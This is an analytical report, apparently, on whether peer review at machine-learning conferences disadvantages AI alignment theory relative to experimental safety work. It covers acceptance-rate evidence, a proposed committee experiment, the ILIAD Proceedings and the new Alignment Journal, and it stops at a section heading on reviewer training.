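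Theory does better than its share of publications would suggest, since agent foundations accounts for one of the seven winners but only 1.7% of published safety papers. Outside the three conferences, AAAI gave its 2023 outstanding paper award to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2023 best paper winners* (2023). The paper examines what goes wrong when someone infers an agent's goals from its behaviour using a false assumption about how the two are related, a central question for alignment theorists.

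The numbers are far too small to support a statistical claim about any method. If the vote on a single paper had gone differently, agent foundations would have had no award. The numbers also can't show that committees favour safety as a whole. Safety papers were 6.4% of acceptances in 2025, and if each of the 62 honoured papers had that chance of being about safety, there would be seven or more safety papers about one time in ten. Seven is more surprising given safety's much lower share in 2023, but the list also uses a looser definition than Silva and Oduro did and includes a benchmark from a track they left out. There is no sign that award committees avoid safety.

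If ICML named the 15 finalists it turned down in 2026, they would make a good comparison group for measuring the effects of an award.

### Prizes that funders set up

Fields that established prizes overlook can get prizes of their own. *The missing Nobels* gives the example of Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who began designing the internet's basic rules in 1973. No Nobel Prize covers computing, and the two did not receive newer awards such as the Turing Award until the early 2000s.

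Safety organisations can move faster than that, as the prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop show. They were for papers that discussed catastrophic risk, which a main-track reviewer might have considered speculative. Counting the entries wouldn't show whether the prizes changed anyone's research, because an author can add a few paragraphs about risk to a finished paper.

HHMI's appointments, a funder's own award in biomedicine, measurably brought some extra attention to the winners' recent work. But members of the National Academy of Sciences make up almost the whole selection committee, so the honour comes from the leaders of the profession as well as from the foundation. A prize awarded by a safety funder's own staff would probably impress mainly people who already trust the funder. For a theorem about agents, a panel of mathematicians with no ties to the funder would be more convincing.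 Such a panel would probably also be a better use of the budget than a larger prize, since prize money was associated with little extra growth.

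## Could something other than gatekeeping explain the pattern?

Agent foundations accounts for only 1.7% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, and reviewers may have had little to do with that. A method can be rare at conferences because reviewers reject it or because few people submit it. An identity connects the two:

share of published papers = share of submissions × method's acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate

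Suppose that conferences accept 25% of safety submissions, about the same as the rate for all papers at NeurIPS in 2025. If 1.7% of safety submissions were on agent foundations and reviewers accepted 25% of those, agent foundations would make up 1.7% of published safety papers. It would have the same share if it made up 5% of submissions and reviewers accepted only 8.5% of them, or if it made up less than 1.7% of submissions and reviewers favoured it, accepting more than 25%.

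| Agent foundations' share of safety submissions | Its acceptance rate | Submissions behind the 37 published papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 50% | 74 |
| 1.7% | 25% | 148 |
| 5% | 8.5% | 435 |

The 37 published papers are consistent with all three rows. Resubmission also means that harsh reviewing raises a method's share of submissions, since a paper that three conferences reject before a fourth accepts it counts as four.

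### Acceptance rates by topic

ICLR is the best place to look for acceptance rates by topic because it makes rejected papers public. NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to publish their reviews. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted NeurIPS 2024 papers but only 268 rejected ones (*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*).

Counting preprints wouldn't fill the gap. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked up 36,113 ICLR submissions in a large database of papers and found 77.1% of them. The missing ones were mainly rejected papers with no preprint.

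Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 by the words in their titles and abstracts. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, but across the 146 topics with enough papers to compare, rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes. Chance explains some of this range, but 19 topics still differed from the overall rate after the strictest correction for making 146 comparisons.

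These rates give a rough idea of how much reviewers' decisions could explain. Silva and Oduro counted about 21 interpretability papers for each one on agent foundations. If reviewers accepted interpretability papers at 46.0% and agent foundations papers at 18.3%, the highest and lowest topic rates at ICLR, their decisions would account for a factor of 2.5. Authors would still have to submit about eight interpretability papers for each one on agent foundations. The factor could be larger, because agent foundations is far too small to be among the 146 topics, and small topics can have more extreme rates. But the 8.5% in the table's last row would be less than half the lowest rate that Xu and colleagues found.

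Earlier studies of ICLR disagree about whether acceptance varies by topic. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) mapped 24,445 submissions so that papers with similar abstracts lie close together. They saw no systematic differences in acceptance between regions of the map and concluded that ICLR was probably not biased toward certain topics. But a gap of ten percentage points would be hard to see on such a map.

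*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that acceptance rates at ICLR 2020 ranged from 10.53% for a cluster of papers on few-shot learning to 53.33% for one on black-box adversarial attacks, in which the attacker can't see a model's inner workings. Those percentages could come from as few as 2 acceptances among 19 papers and 8 among 15, so chance may have produced much of the range.

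Area chairs might also treat topics differently after reviewers have given their scores. Xu and colleagues compared papers with nearly the same average score. Around a score of 5.0 out of 10, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6%, and the five least successful had 6.6%. This contrast exaggerates the usual difference because it compares only the extremes. It also pools six years in which the chance of acceptance at a given score changed. Between 2024 and 2026 alone, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points, depending on the area.

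In 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.18 percentage points. If a typical topic had about 80 papers there, chance alone would produce a gap of about five points. Xu and colleagues tested all 146 topics jointly and found that topic helps to predict acceptance once the score is known, and that differences in reviewers' confidence or the length of reviews did not explain this. But chance would produce a result that strong about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence from 48,800 papers. So for most topics, the area chair's decision probably adds little to any advantage or disadvantage already in the scores. Any adjustment may also be fair, since an area chair may know that one research community scores more harshly than another.

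### What ICLR's rates show about safety

None of these studies gives a rate for alignment alone. The closest official category at ICLR in 2024 was "societal considerations", which combined safety with fairness and privacy. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports that ICLR accepted 30% of the papers in this category, compared with about 31% of all papers. But Xu and colleagues list a "Societal/Fairness" label from that year among the three most disadvantaged, though they warn that its definition may be ambiguous. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither covers safety separately.

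Some of the narrower topics in Xu and colleagues' data are close to safety. In 2026, ICLR accepted 28.7% of papers on reducing language models' false statements and 29.1% of papers on using a language model as a judge, a technique relevant to scalable oversight. It accepted 28.5% of all papers that year. In 2025, it accepted more than 40% of the papers on each topic and 32.2% of papers overall.

New topics in general did well in 2025. The ten fast-growing topics that Xu and colleagues picked out had an average acceptance rate of 40.5%, compared with 27.5% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. Reviewers also gave the papers on new topics higher scores that year, so those papers may have been better. If reviewers do favor fashionable topics, red-teaming of language models would have benefited in recent years, but agent foundations would not.

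ICLR accepted 50% of the papers on learning theory in 2024, far above its overall rate, which counts against the idea that machine learning reviewers dislike theory. Papers on agent foundations may still do worse, because learning theory has an established literature and plenty of reviewers who know it.

*From Replication to Redesign* also shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions many thousands of times. They ranked the papers by the results and accepted as many as the conference had. This process accepted 51% of papers on societal considerations and 12% of those on learning theory. The papers it accepted averaged 20.0 citations, and those the human reviewers accepted averaged 19.4. A different judge therefore produced a very different mix of subjects, with no obvious loss of quality as measured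 by citations. But a small language model probably differs from human reviewers far more than two human committees differ from each other, and the researchers suspect that it had trouble with the mathematics.

No known study reports acceptance rates for separate alignment methods, or links the makeup of a program committee to what happened to alignment papers. The acceptance rates would be fairly easy to get from ICLR's records, by running Silva and Oduro's classifier over the rejected papers and counting those on each method. If agent foundations papers are spread across the ten conferences in proportion to each conference's size, ICLR accepted five or six of them between 2020 and 2025. That would imply about 20 submissions at a 25% acceptance rate, or about 65 at 8.5%.

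A comparison of acceptance rates should include withdrawn papers. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which was 27.4% of valid submissions but 38.9% of those that received a decision, since authors withdrew 5,042 (ICLR, 2026). If theorists withdraw more readily after bad reviews, leaving out those papers would hide the effect of those reviews.

### New experiments, grants and company research

Much of the shift toward experiments probably happened because capable language models made more experiments possible. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports the same jump after 2023 that Silva and Oduro found, based on a count of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that runs into 2026. Before NeurIPS had met that year, there were already 999 safety papers, or 8.3% of the total. In the early years there were hardly any papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming or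 monitoring. Researchers couldn't usefully test whether a model would scheme until there were models capable of it.

The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, which makes it unlikely that a few organisers at one of them caused the growth. The similarity doesn't rule out a change in reviewers' taste, because many people review for all three.

New experiments can explain why agent foundations' share of papers fell, but not why the field's number of papers barely rose as the conferences grew. One way to investigate is to look at work that no conference had reviewed. If agent foundations also became a smaller share of forum posts and preprints, researchers' interests had probably shifted, whatever reviewers thought. Preprints are the weaker test, because many authors write them with a conference in mind.

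Grants may also have favoured some methods, but dedicated safety funders can't directly account for most of the recent papers. The researchers behind the count searched each paper's full text for names on a list of safety organisations and funders. They found a connection for five of nine safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026, so most of the growth came from people outside the organised safety community. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would barely change the result.

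Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that funds safety research, in 120 papers, and thanked no other philanthropic funder in more than ten. Its preferences could therefore have affected the field's early direction, though the published totals don't show which methods the 120 papers used. The data behind the count include a subject for every paper, so researchers could compare the subjects of papers with and without a safety funder.

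Jobs may matter more than grants. A student who learns to run experiments on language models can work at almost any AI company, while one who proves theorems about idealised agents has fewer choices. That difference would push students toward experiments even if every reviewer were neutral, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Companies also publish research on their own websites without conference review. This lets them release results quickly, and their employees depend less on conference papers for their next job than academics do. Companies still publish at conferences, though. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers, Google DeepMind has authors on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Without a similar count of what companies publish only on their own sites, we can't tell how much research is missing from the conferences.

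Company publishing could plausibly explain why the newer count includes only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, since both subjects benefit from access to the most advanced models. It doesn't explain the scarcity of agent foundations papers well, because theorists don't need that access. If anything, company publishing makes conference programmes look less experimental than alignment research is.

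### Why theorists might not submit

Alignment theorists may not need a conference's approval. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how people concerned about catastrophic AI risk build a community and produce knowledge, including through web forums and prize competitions. In Silva and Oduro's summary, the members share methods, commitments and overlapping networks of funders. The community developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary.

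Within such a community, a forum post can bring a theorist readers, a grant or a job within days. A conference paper takes months, and the theorist has to explain the community's vocabulary to outsiders. A theorist whose funders already read the forum gains little from that effort.

Funders, prize judges and well-known members act as the forum's own gatekeepers by deciding whose ideas get attention. An outsider may find their standards harder to learn than those in a conference's published review form. A theorist can therefore be well respected by safety researchers but have almost no standing in machine learning. If theorists write only for a friendly audience, their readers may also miss weaknesses, such as an idea that duplicates work in another field.

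Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture but don't count submissions, so their account makes self-selection plausible without showing how common it is. Advice that members give one another adds a little more evidence. *You should go to ML conferences* tells readers of the forum LessWrong that parts of alignment are now mainstream at these conferences, and classes about a third of one set of ICML best papers as relevant to safety or alignment. Readers who already attended wouldn't need advice to go, although attending a conference is much easier than getting a paper accepted.

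Many more people are willing to do theoretical alignment work than one would guess from conference programmes. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is studying a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

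An application is only a plan for research, and AISI doesn't say how many of the 800 applications were theoretical. Its reviewers also judged whether each proposal was feasible and "actionable", which may have favoured practical work. But the response suggests that funding can attract people who had not been publishing on alignment at machine learning conferences. An economist who joins the field this way might send their paper to an economics journal, and the counts of conference papers would miss it.

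The programme could also help to distinguish rejection from a lack of submissions. If AISI asked all 101 shortlisted teams where they submitted their papers and what happened to those papers, it would have a record of submissions as well as acceptances. The 41 teams it turned down would show what similar researchers do without the grant.

### Why equal acceptance rates wouldn't settle it

Even if ICLR's records showed the same acceptance rate for agent foundations as for interpretability, reviewers could still be gatekeeping, because authors choose what to submit partly by guessing what reviewers will accept. Teo found that economists similarly send papers to editors who share their interests.

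Suppose there are 100 papers on interpretability and 100 equally good ones on agent foundations. Reviewers would accept the best 20 interpretability papers but only the best 10 on agent foundations, because they hold theory to a higher standard. Authors know roughly how likely their papers are to be accepted and don't submit those with no chance.

| | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
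| Papers written | 100 | 100 |
| Papers submitted | 80 | 40 |
| Papers accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 25% |

The rates are equal even though reviewers have halved the number of agent foundations papers. In the identity, the whole difference appears as a lower share of submissions, so a researcher might attribute it to authors' choices when reviewers caused it. The effect can grow over time, because students who expect rejection may not write such papers.

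A low acceptance rate for agent foundations wouldn't prove that reviewers are unfair either, because theorists new to machine learning may submit many unfinished papers. But the estimate that authors submit about eight times as many interpretability papers as agent foundations papers doesn't show that reviewers are blameless, because theorists may have held some papers back.

Asking theorists about papers they chose not to submit would give some idea of how many there are. It would also show how they expected reviewers to respond. To test whether they were right, someone would have to ask reviewers to judge the papers.

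### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would have two committees with known and deliberately different members judge the same alignment papers. When NeurIPS ran duplicate committees in 2014, the organisers adjusted the split by hand so that both had experts in every area. That was sensible for measuring noise, but it removed the difference in membership that this test would need.

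The organisers of the new experiment would collect papers on interpretability and on alignment theory, without authors' names. They would recruit one committee in the usual way and another with an alignment theorist among each paper's reviewers. Both would use the same form and accept papers by the same rule. If o and m are the acceptance rates of the ordinary and mixed committees, and T and I stand for theory and interpretability, the effect of the committee's makeup on theory is

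D = (m_T − o_T) − (m_I − o_I)

Suppose the ordinary committee accepts 15% of theory papers and 25% of interpretability papers, and the mixed committee accepts 33% and 28%. D is (33 − 15) − (28 − 25), or 15 percentage points. Subtracting the change for interpretability removes the effect of any general leniency in the mixed committee. A second ordinary committee should judge the same papers to show how large D can be by chance.

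The experiment would need roughly 170 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a D of 15 points, if two committees disagree about a quarter of papers, as they did at NeurIPS. The ten conferences probably receive only about 25 agent foundations submissions a year between them, assuming reviewers accept a quarter of them, so the organisers would have to include other theoretical work on alignment and commission papers from theorists who don't normally submit.

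Commissioning papers would have a second advantage, because it would bring in some of the work that expected rejection now keeps away. The organisers could pay theorists to turn promising forum posts into conference papers. These possible results would then point to different causes:

| Ordinary committee's decisions on commissioned theory papers | Mixed committee's decisions on the same papers | Most likely explanation |
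|---|---|---|
| Accepts them about as often as interpretability papers | Much the same | Theorists submit too little, for reasons other than unfair reviewing |
| Accepts few | Accepts many more | The committee's makeup affects which methods succeed |
| Accepts few | Accepts few | The papers are weak, or both committees apply a standard that theory can't meet |

With 340 papers and three committees of four reviewers per paper, the experiment would require about 4,100 reviews, just over 5% of the 76,139 that ICLR collected for 2026. Finding the theorists would be harder, because the mixed committee would need 68 of them if each reviewed five papers, and many would know the authors.

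Even a large D wouldn't show which committee was right, since the theorists might be too lenient towards their own field. The organisers could check this by adding papers with serious planted errors, such as a false theorem or an assumption that makes the result trivial. A mixed committee that accepted more sound theory papers and caught at least as many planted errors would be the better judge of theory. If it also accepted more flawed papers, some of its extra acceptances would be favouritism.

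## What happens when alignment researchers run their own venues?

Alignment theorists can start their own venues and choose the reviewers. Deep learning researchers did this in 2013, when Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded ICLR, now one of the field's main conferences.

### How far ICLR is a precedent

ICLR began as a three-day meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona, next to an established conference on AI and statistics. Its founders, Bengio and LeCun, wrote in their announcement, *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, that there was "currently no common venue" for people interested in representation learning, the study of how a machine can learn for itself which features of its data matter. The announcement contains no complaint about hostile reviewers. Rejection by other conferences may well have played some part, since Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers a stigma around deep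 learning, but the lack of a common venue would have been reason enough to start one.

The founders also listed a broad range of topics, including kernel learning, the family of methods that includes support vector machines, which once competed with neural networks.

They broke further with custom in reviewing. Under ICLR's first *Call for Papers*, the conference kept reviews and comments online even for rejected papers, which authors could submit elsewhere. KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), whose author had recently had one paper accepted there and another rejected, described this openness as a way to collect data on publishing as well as to find good papers. Researchers who compare acceptance rates by topic still depend on those data.

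ICLR first met the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, so outsiders already had reason to take deep learning seriously. Deep learning's success probably contributed more to ICLR's standing than ICLR contributed to deep learning's. Agent foundations has had no comparable success.

FAccT is a less encouraging precedent. It grew out of workshops held alongside larger conferences such as NeurIPS, and it gave ethics researchers a dedicated venue. But it stayed small, and the main machine learning conferences did not take up all of its subjects. Silva and Oduro found that papers on race still appear far more often at the ethics conferences. Alignment theorists could likewise end up with a respected venue whose papers most machine learning researchers never read.

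### Review on the forums

Alignment researchers have had a venue of a sort for years. Much of the early work appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for more technical discussion. The Alignment Forum's founders thought they might have started a conference or a journal two decades earlier, but they built a website because they expected it to allow faster and more thorough peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) observes that people in the field still use several media, not only papers, to exchange new ideas more quickly.

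The forums do some things better than a conference. The most interested readers can comment within hours, whereas an editor has to guess who they are. A large group of readers may also spot a problem that three reviewers would miss, and the author can correct the post the same day.

Nobody on a forum is responsible for making sure an obscure post gets a careful reading. The Alignment Journal's plans describe forum feedback as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. Universities regard reviewing on a forum as informal, so a mathematician who spends a week checking a proof in a comment thread usually gets no credit for it. The post's author also can't tell a hiring committee or a journalist that the result has passed peer review.

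LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which members reassess older posts and vote on them, though a post is reassessed only if somebody volunteers. Members disagree about whether more reviewing would help. One complained that much alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. This member doubted that reviewers would fix the problem, because they would have to reason better than the authors did, and expected most reviews to repeat old disagreements. Another member suggested publishing the top-voted posts as something like a journal, with short reviews from researchers who disagreed.

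Academics and alignment researchers who publish on forums often distrust each other. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, some academics find alignment work sloppy and think its authors reinvent old ideas, ignore earlier literature and avoid their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers think academics work too slowly, avoid the hard problems and hesitate to criticise misleading papers in public. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these complaints. They also think conferences and companies favour experiments over theory "partly for good reasons".

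### The Proceedings of ILIAD

Their first attempt to combine the two kinds of review was the Proceedings of ILIAD, attached to an alignment conference that drew about 120 people in the late summer of 2024. The first issue contained nine workshop papers and appeared more than eight months after the conference. ICML took three months this year to decide on more than 24,000 papers. The ILIAD organisers called their delay "silly" and set a two-month limit for later issues. They had little experience of reviewing, had other priorities, and found it hard to hold every paper to the same standard.

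They also assigned reviewers at random. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, often outside their expertise, and theorists make the same complaint about conferences. Alignment theory includes decision theory, learning theory and statistical physics, among other subjects, and an expert in one may know little about another. A small alignment venue therefore has to match papers with reviewers as carefully as a large conference does, but with far fewer people to choose from.

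The organisers had worried most about getting too few papers, but they reported about 25 submissions to the Proceedings. If reviewers accept a quarter of agent foundations papers, the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count would together receive about 25 agent foundations submissions a year. The comparison is loose, because ILIAD covers more than agent foundations and its authors could also submit the same work to a conference. But it suggests that theorists will write papers for reviewers they expect to understand their work, or at least for a venue that asks for less polish.

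For the second issue, in 2025, the organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. Reviewing cost them roughly $850 a paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer once the conference was over. The conference deadline could explain the prompt reports just as well as the payments could, so controlled experiments are better evidence of how payment affects reviewers.

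The organisers also offered $100 to one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public description of what the paper does, where it is weak and who might want to read it. They expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the wording, but very few did.

Some of these abstracts contain criticisms that might have led another venue to reject the paper. An anonymous reviewer wrote that one result, about when a randomly initialised neural network behaves like a random function, was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. A conference reviewer could easily have ignored its usefulness and marked the paper down for lack of originality.

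Another paper, by Demski, concerns updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. Demski examines when such an agent would choose to rewrite itself. The first theorem states that, in certain problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The second gives conditions under which that trust is justified. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". Herrmann thought the paper's value lay in making precise what counts as a fair test of a decision theory.

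The organisers picked these examples to advertise the idea, so the average abstract may be less informative. They also ask reviewers not to give an overall verdict, so an outsider who reads the abstract learns a paper's weaknesses but not how good the reviewers thought it was. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper.

### The Alignment Journal

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay have since turned the experiment into a permanent journal. The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who for now settle editorial policy by consensus. They handle appeals themselves but usually pass papers to an action editor, whose job is much like an area chair's. The journal also has seven advisers, who can't normally make editorial decisions, though one may act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

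The journal's first-year funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given some support, and NTT Research has contributed in kind. The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also houses ILIAD, but the plan is for it to become independent.

Reviewers can earn more than they did at ILIAD, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper. One suggested scale pays $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with a further $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The organisers realise that other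 academics could see this as a way for researchers to "pocket philanthropic money". Some of the most suitable reviewers, such as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let them send it to a charity.

The editors judge papers mainly by three criteria:

- Correctness means that readers should be able to believe the claims. Authors have to state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary.
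- Insight means that a paper improves our principled understanding of intelligent systems. It needn't be novel in the strict sense, and a better benchmark score doesn't generally count.
- Value means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

The third criterion is as subjective as ICML's question about whether others will build on a paper, but it concerns a much smaller group of readers. A theorem that matters to 20 specialists could meet the journal's criterion but not ICML's.

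The editors also want every paper to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They reject several kinds of work without review, including much of what the main conferences publish. The table lists their rules alongside the shares that Silva and Oduro found.

| Kind of work | Share of conference safety papers, 2020–2025 | Alignment Journal's policy |
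|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 34.9% | Declines papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Red-teaming | 19.3% | Declines attacks and defences that don't engage with theory |
| Alignment training | 18.2% | Declines techniques without a principled basis that authors judge mainly by performance |
| Agent foundations | 1.7% | Especially welcomes work linking it to alignment |
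| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.5% | Declines them unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Work that includes a study of people | 1.1% | Currently unlikely to review papers on human-AI interaction |

Many of the conference papers in the first three rows would need some added theory before an editor at the journal sent them to reviewers. This is a tilt in the report's sense, and a stronger one than anybody has demonstrated at ICML or NeurIPS. But the editors announce it, and the authors they turn away have plenty of other places to publish. The same people had earlier planned to keep almost all interpretability work out of the ILIAD Proceedings because it had other venues.

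The editors welcome experiments that test a general claim, and they ask specifically for rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. NeurIPS, by comparison, wants negative results to be surprising.

The journal lets authors use AI freely. Its editors may run an AI detector on submissions, but they plan to treat a high score only as a reason to look more closely. This year's position paper track at NeurIPS also used a detector, and authors who let a language model write much of a paper risked automatic rejection.

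### What the journal has received so far

The Alignment Journal, which had previously required an invitation to submit, opened to all authors on October 22, 2026. Its home page that day listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. This is normal for a new journal, but it means readers can't yet judge the editors' decisions.

The submissions do show what kind of work the journal attracts. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* is about using a panel of AI systems to approve another system's actions when none of the panel fully shares the user's goals. Suppose an action's benefit to the user always equals its benefit to reviewer A plus half its benefit to reviewer B. If each reviewer honestly approves only actions that don't make it worse off, then any action both approve can't harm the user, even though neither reviewer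 is aligned. To go ahead despite one objection, the user needs a similar relationship to hold after any one reviewer is removed. The paper proves a general version of this and adds experiments with existing models. The theorem doesn't depend on those models, so it easily passes the deletion test.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* asks when an AI system that strongly pursues an approximation of human values will cause a catastrophe. *General Agents Contain World Models* extends a theorem about what a capable agent must know about its surroundings to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. In 2024, ICLR gave an honourable mention to a paper on a related question, so a conference might have accepted *General Agents* too.

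The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, is the least likely to be accepted elsewhere. It covers more than 20 proposals for controlling a superintelligent AI, from shutdown buttons to AI debate, and focuses on their limitations. Such a survey has no experiment or theorem for a main-track reviewer to check. It had two of the three reviewers it needed, more than any of the other papers.

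### Can insiders judge fairly?

Specialist editors have an advantage over most ICML reviewers because someone on the board can tell whether a new definition of agency solves a known problem or just renames it. Other fields benefit from specialist editors too. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced a week later that it too would take papers all year round, having previously reviewed them in one annual batch for its conference. Its organisers had found that when they assigned all reviewers at once, they chose people for their availability and not necessarily their expertise. Editors who know a paper's topic will now choose its reviewers. Reinforcement learning is a mainstream subject with thousands of researchers, so the same complaint from alignment theorists is unlikely to be just an excuse.

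The danger is that the editors' tastes become the field's. The journal describes its topics as "naturally influenced by the expertise of our editorial board". In economics, Önder and colleagues found that an editor's earlier interests barely affected what the *American Economic Review* published, but that journal had a long history and close rivals to keep up with. The new journal's eight founding editors have much more freedom because it has no past issues.

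An exchange on LessWrong shows how the journal's scope depends on its editors. After the journal's first announcement, one user asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment lack settled concepts or data. The organisers replied that they could review a subject well only if they had a good editor for it. They also feared that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field. The board now includes a philosopher, Seth Lazar, and the journal lists moral philosophy as a welcome topic. But theorists whose ideas are still too vague to be shown wrong will probably keep posting on the forum. The organisers still apply some of the standards of ordinary technical research, because they want people who hold those standards to respect the journal.

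Personal ties could also matter more here than at ICML. Every submission must already be public as a preprint under its authors' names, so reviewers can find out who wrote it. At the *Journal of Human Resources*, where reviewers could also see names, Carrell and colleagues found that reviewers were somewhat kinder to people they had ties with, and alignment theory is a much smaller field than labour economics.

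Anyone may volunteer to review a listed paper, subject to an editor's approval. Volunteers are likely to be interested and prompt, but they may also be sympathetic. Zachary Lipton had the same worry about interpretability reviewers who bid for the papers they like. The organisers think this is probably much less of a problem than letting authors suggest reviewers, which they also plan to allow. Editors will typically invite no more than one person suggested by an author.

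The Alignment Journal is trying to reach reviewers outside alignment research. It is developing software that uses a language model to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields, including people with few links to the authors through citations or colleagues. Bad suggestions do little harm because the editor can ignore them. If the software works, an economist unfamiliar with the Alignment Forum might review a paper on incentives for AI systems. Such a reviewer would catch the reinvented ideas that academics complain about, and a favourable report would carry more weight outside the field than one from another alignment researcher.

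### Will anyone else be convinced?

A journal can only confer legitimacy if people outside it respect its decisions. Commenters on the first announcement thought it read as if written for LessWrong, with phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "status-chasing bottleneck". One warned that academics might feel it wasn't addressed to them. The organisers answered that this was how they talked, and promised more conventional wording. The episode is minor, but the original wording might have put off a mathematician who was deciding whether to submit.

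The board should look more familiar to academics. At least four of the eight senior editors have university posts, at MIT, Toronto, University College London and Stanford. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year and works on AI safety at OpenAI, is an adviser. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the senior editors, also co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. His two roles connect the board to the conferences, but they also give one person a say over two of the few places where alignment theory can be formally published.

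Students may hesitate to submit to the journal, whatever they think of its board. The ILIAD Proceedings let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, but the journal allows this only if the later version adds something substantial. A student who sends it a theorem gives up the chance to publish that theorem at NeurIPS, which employers would recognise. Established researchers can take that risk more easily, so they may write most of the journal's early papers.

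If the new journal attracts the best theory papers, the conferences may receive even fewer of them. The conferences' share of agent foundations papers would then fall for a reason unrelated to reviewers' tastes. Program chairs would also have fewer theorists to recruit as reviewers, unless they counted papers in the new journal as qualifications.

The organisers intend to publish aggregate data on their decisions. They could also ask on the submission form whether a conference had already rejected the paper, and on what grounds. Authors who had never submitted to a conference could say why. Within a year or two, the organisers would have a record of theory papers that conferences had rejected, along with specialists' opinions of the same work.

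## Which reforms does the evidence support?

Alignment theorists who don't want to wait for their own journal to earn a reputation could try to change the conferences. Journals and conferences have tested several reforms in experiments. Paying reviewers and shortening deadlines made reviewing faster or brought in more reviews but didn't change reviewers' judgements, and training mostly had no measurable effect. Hiding authors' names changed verdicts, but it can't correct a bias against a method. Changing who reviews might correct it, because reviewers with different expertise give the same work different scores. Nobody has shown that the resulting verdicts are better, though.

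### Paying reviewers

Payment brings in more reviews and brings them in sooner. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* that covered all 2,061 people its editors invited to review over about 20 months. They randomly assigned each person to one of four sets of terms, and Boudreau gives the results:

| Terms | Invitations accepted | Median time to submit a review |
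|---|---|---|
| Six-week deadline | 67.6% | 47.8 days |
| Four-week deadline | 64.1% | 35.5 days |
| Four-week deadline, with $100 for meeting it | 72.0% | 27.2 days |
| Six-week deadline, with each reviewer's speed posted online by name | 61.1% | Slightly faster than the six-week deadline alone |

The shorter deadline saved 12 days at no cost, and the payment saved another eight. Neither measurably changed reviewers' recommendations or editors' ratings of their reports.

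Cotton and colleagues (2025) offered $250 for any completed review at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, alternating between two-week periods with and without the offer. With the offer, 206 of 414 invitations led to a review (49.8%), compared with 127 of 301 without it (42.2%). Editors saw no difference in quality. Most of the paid reviewers would have reviewed anyway, so each extra review cost the journal about $1,600.

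At $250 each, the 90,822 main-track reviews at ICML 2026 would have cost about $23 million. A conference would do better to pay only the specialists it can't otherwise recruit, since payment could attract different reviewers but doesn't seem to change a reviewer's opinion.

### Training and checklists

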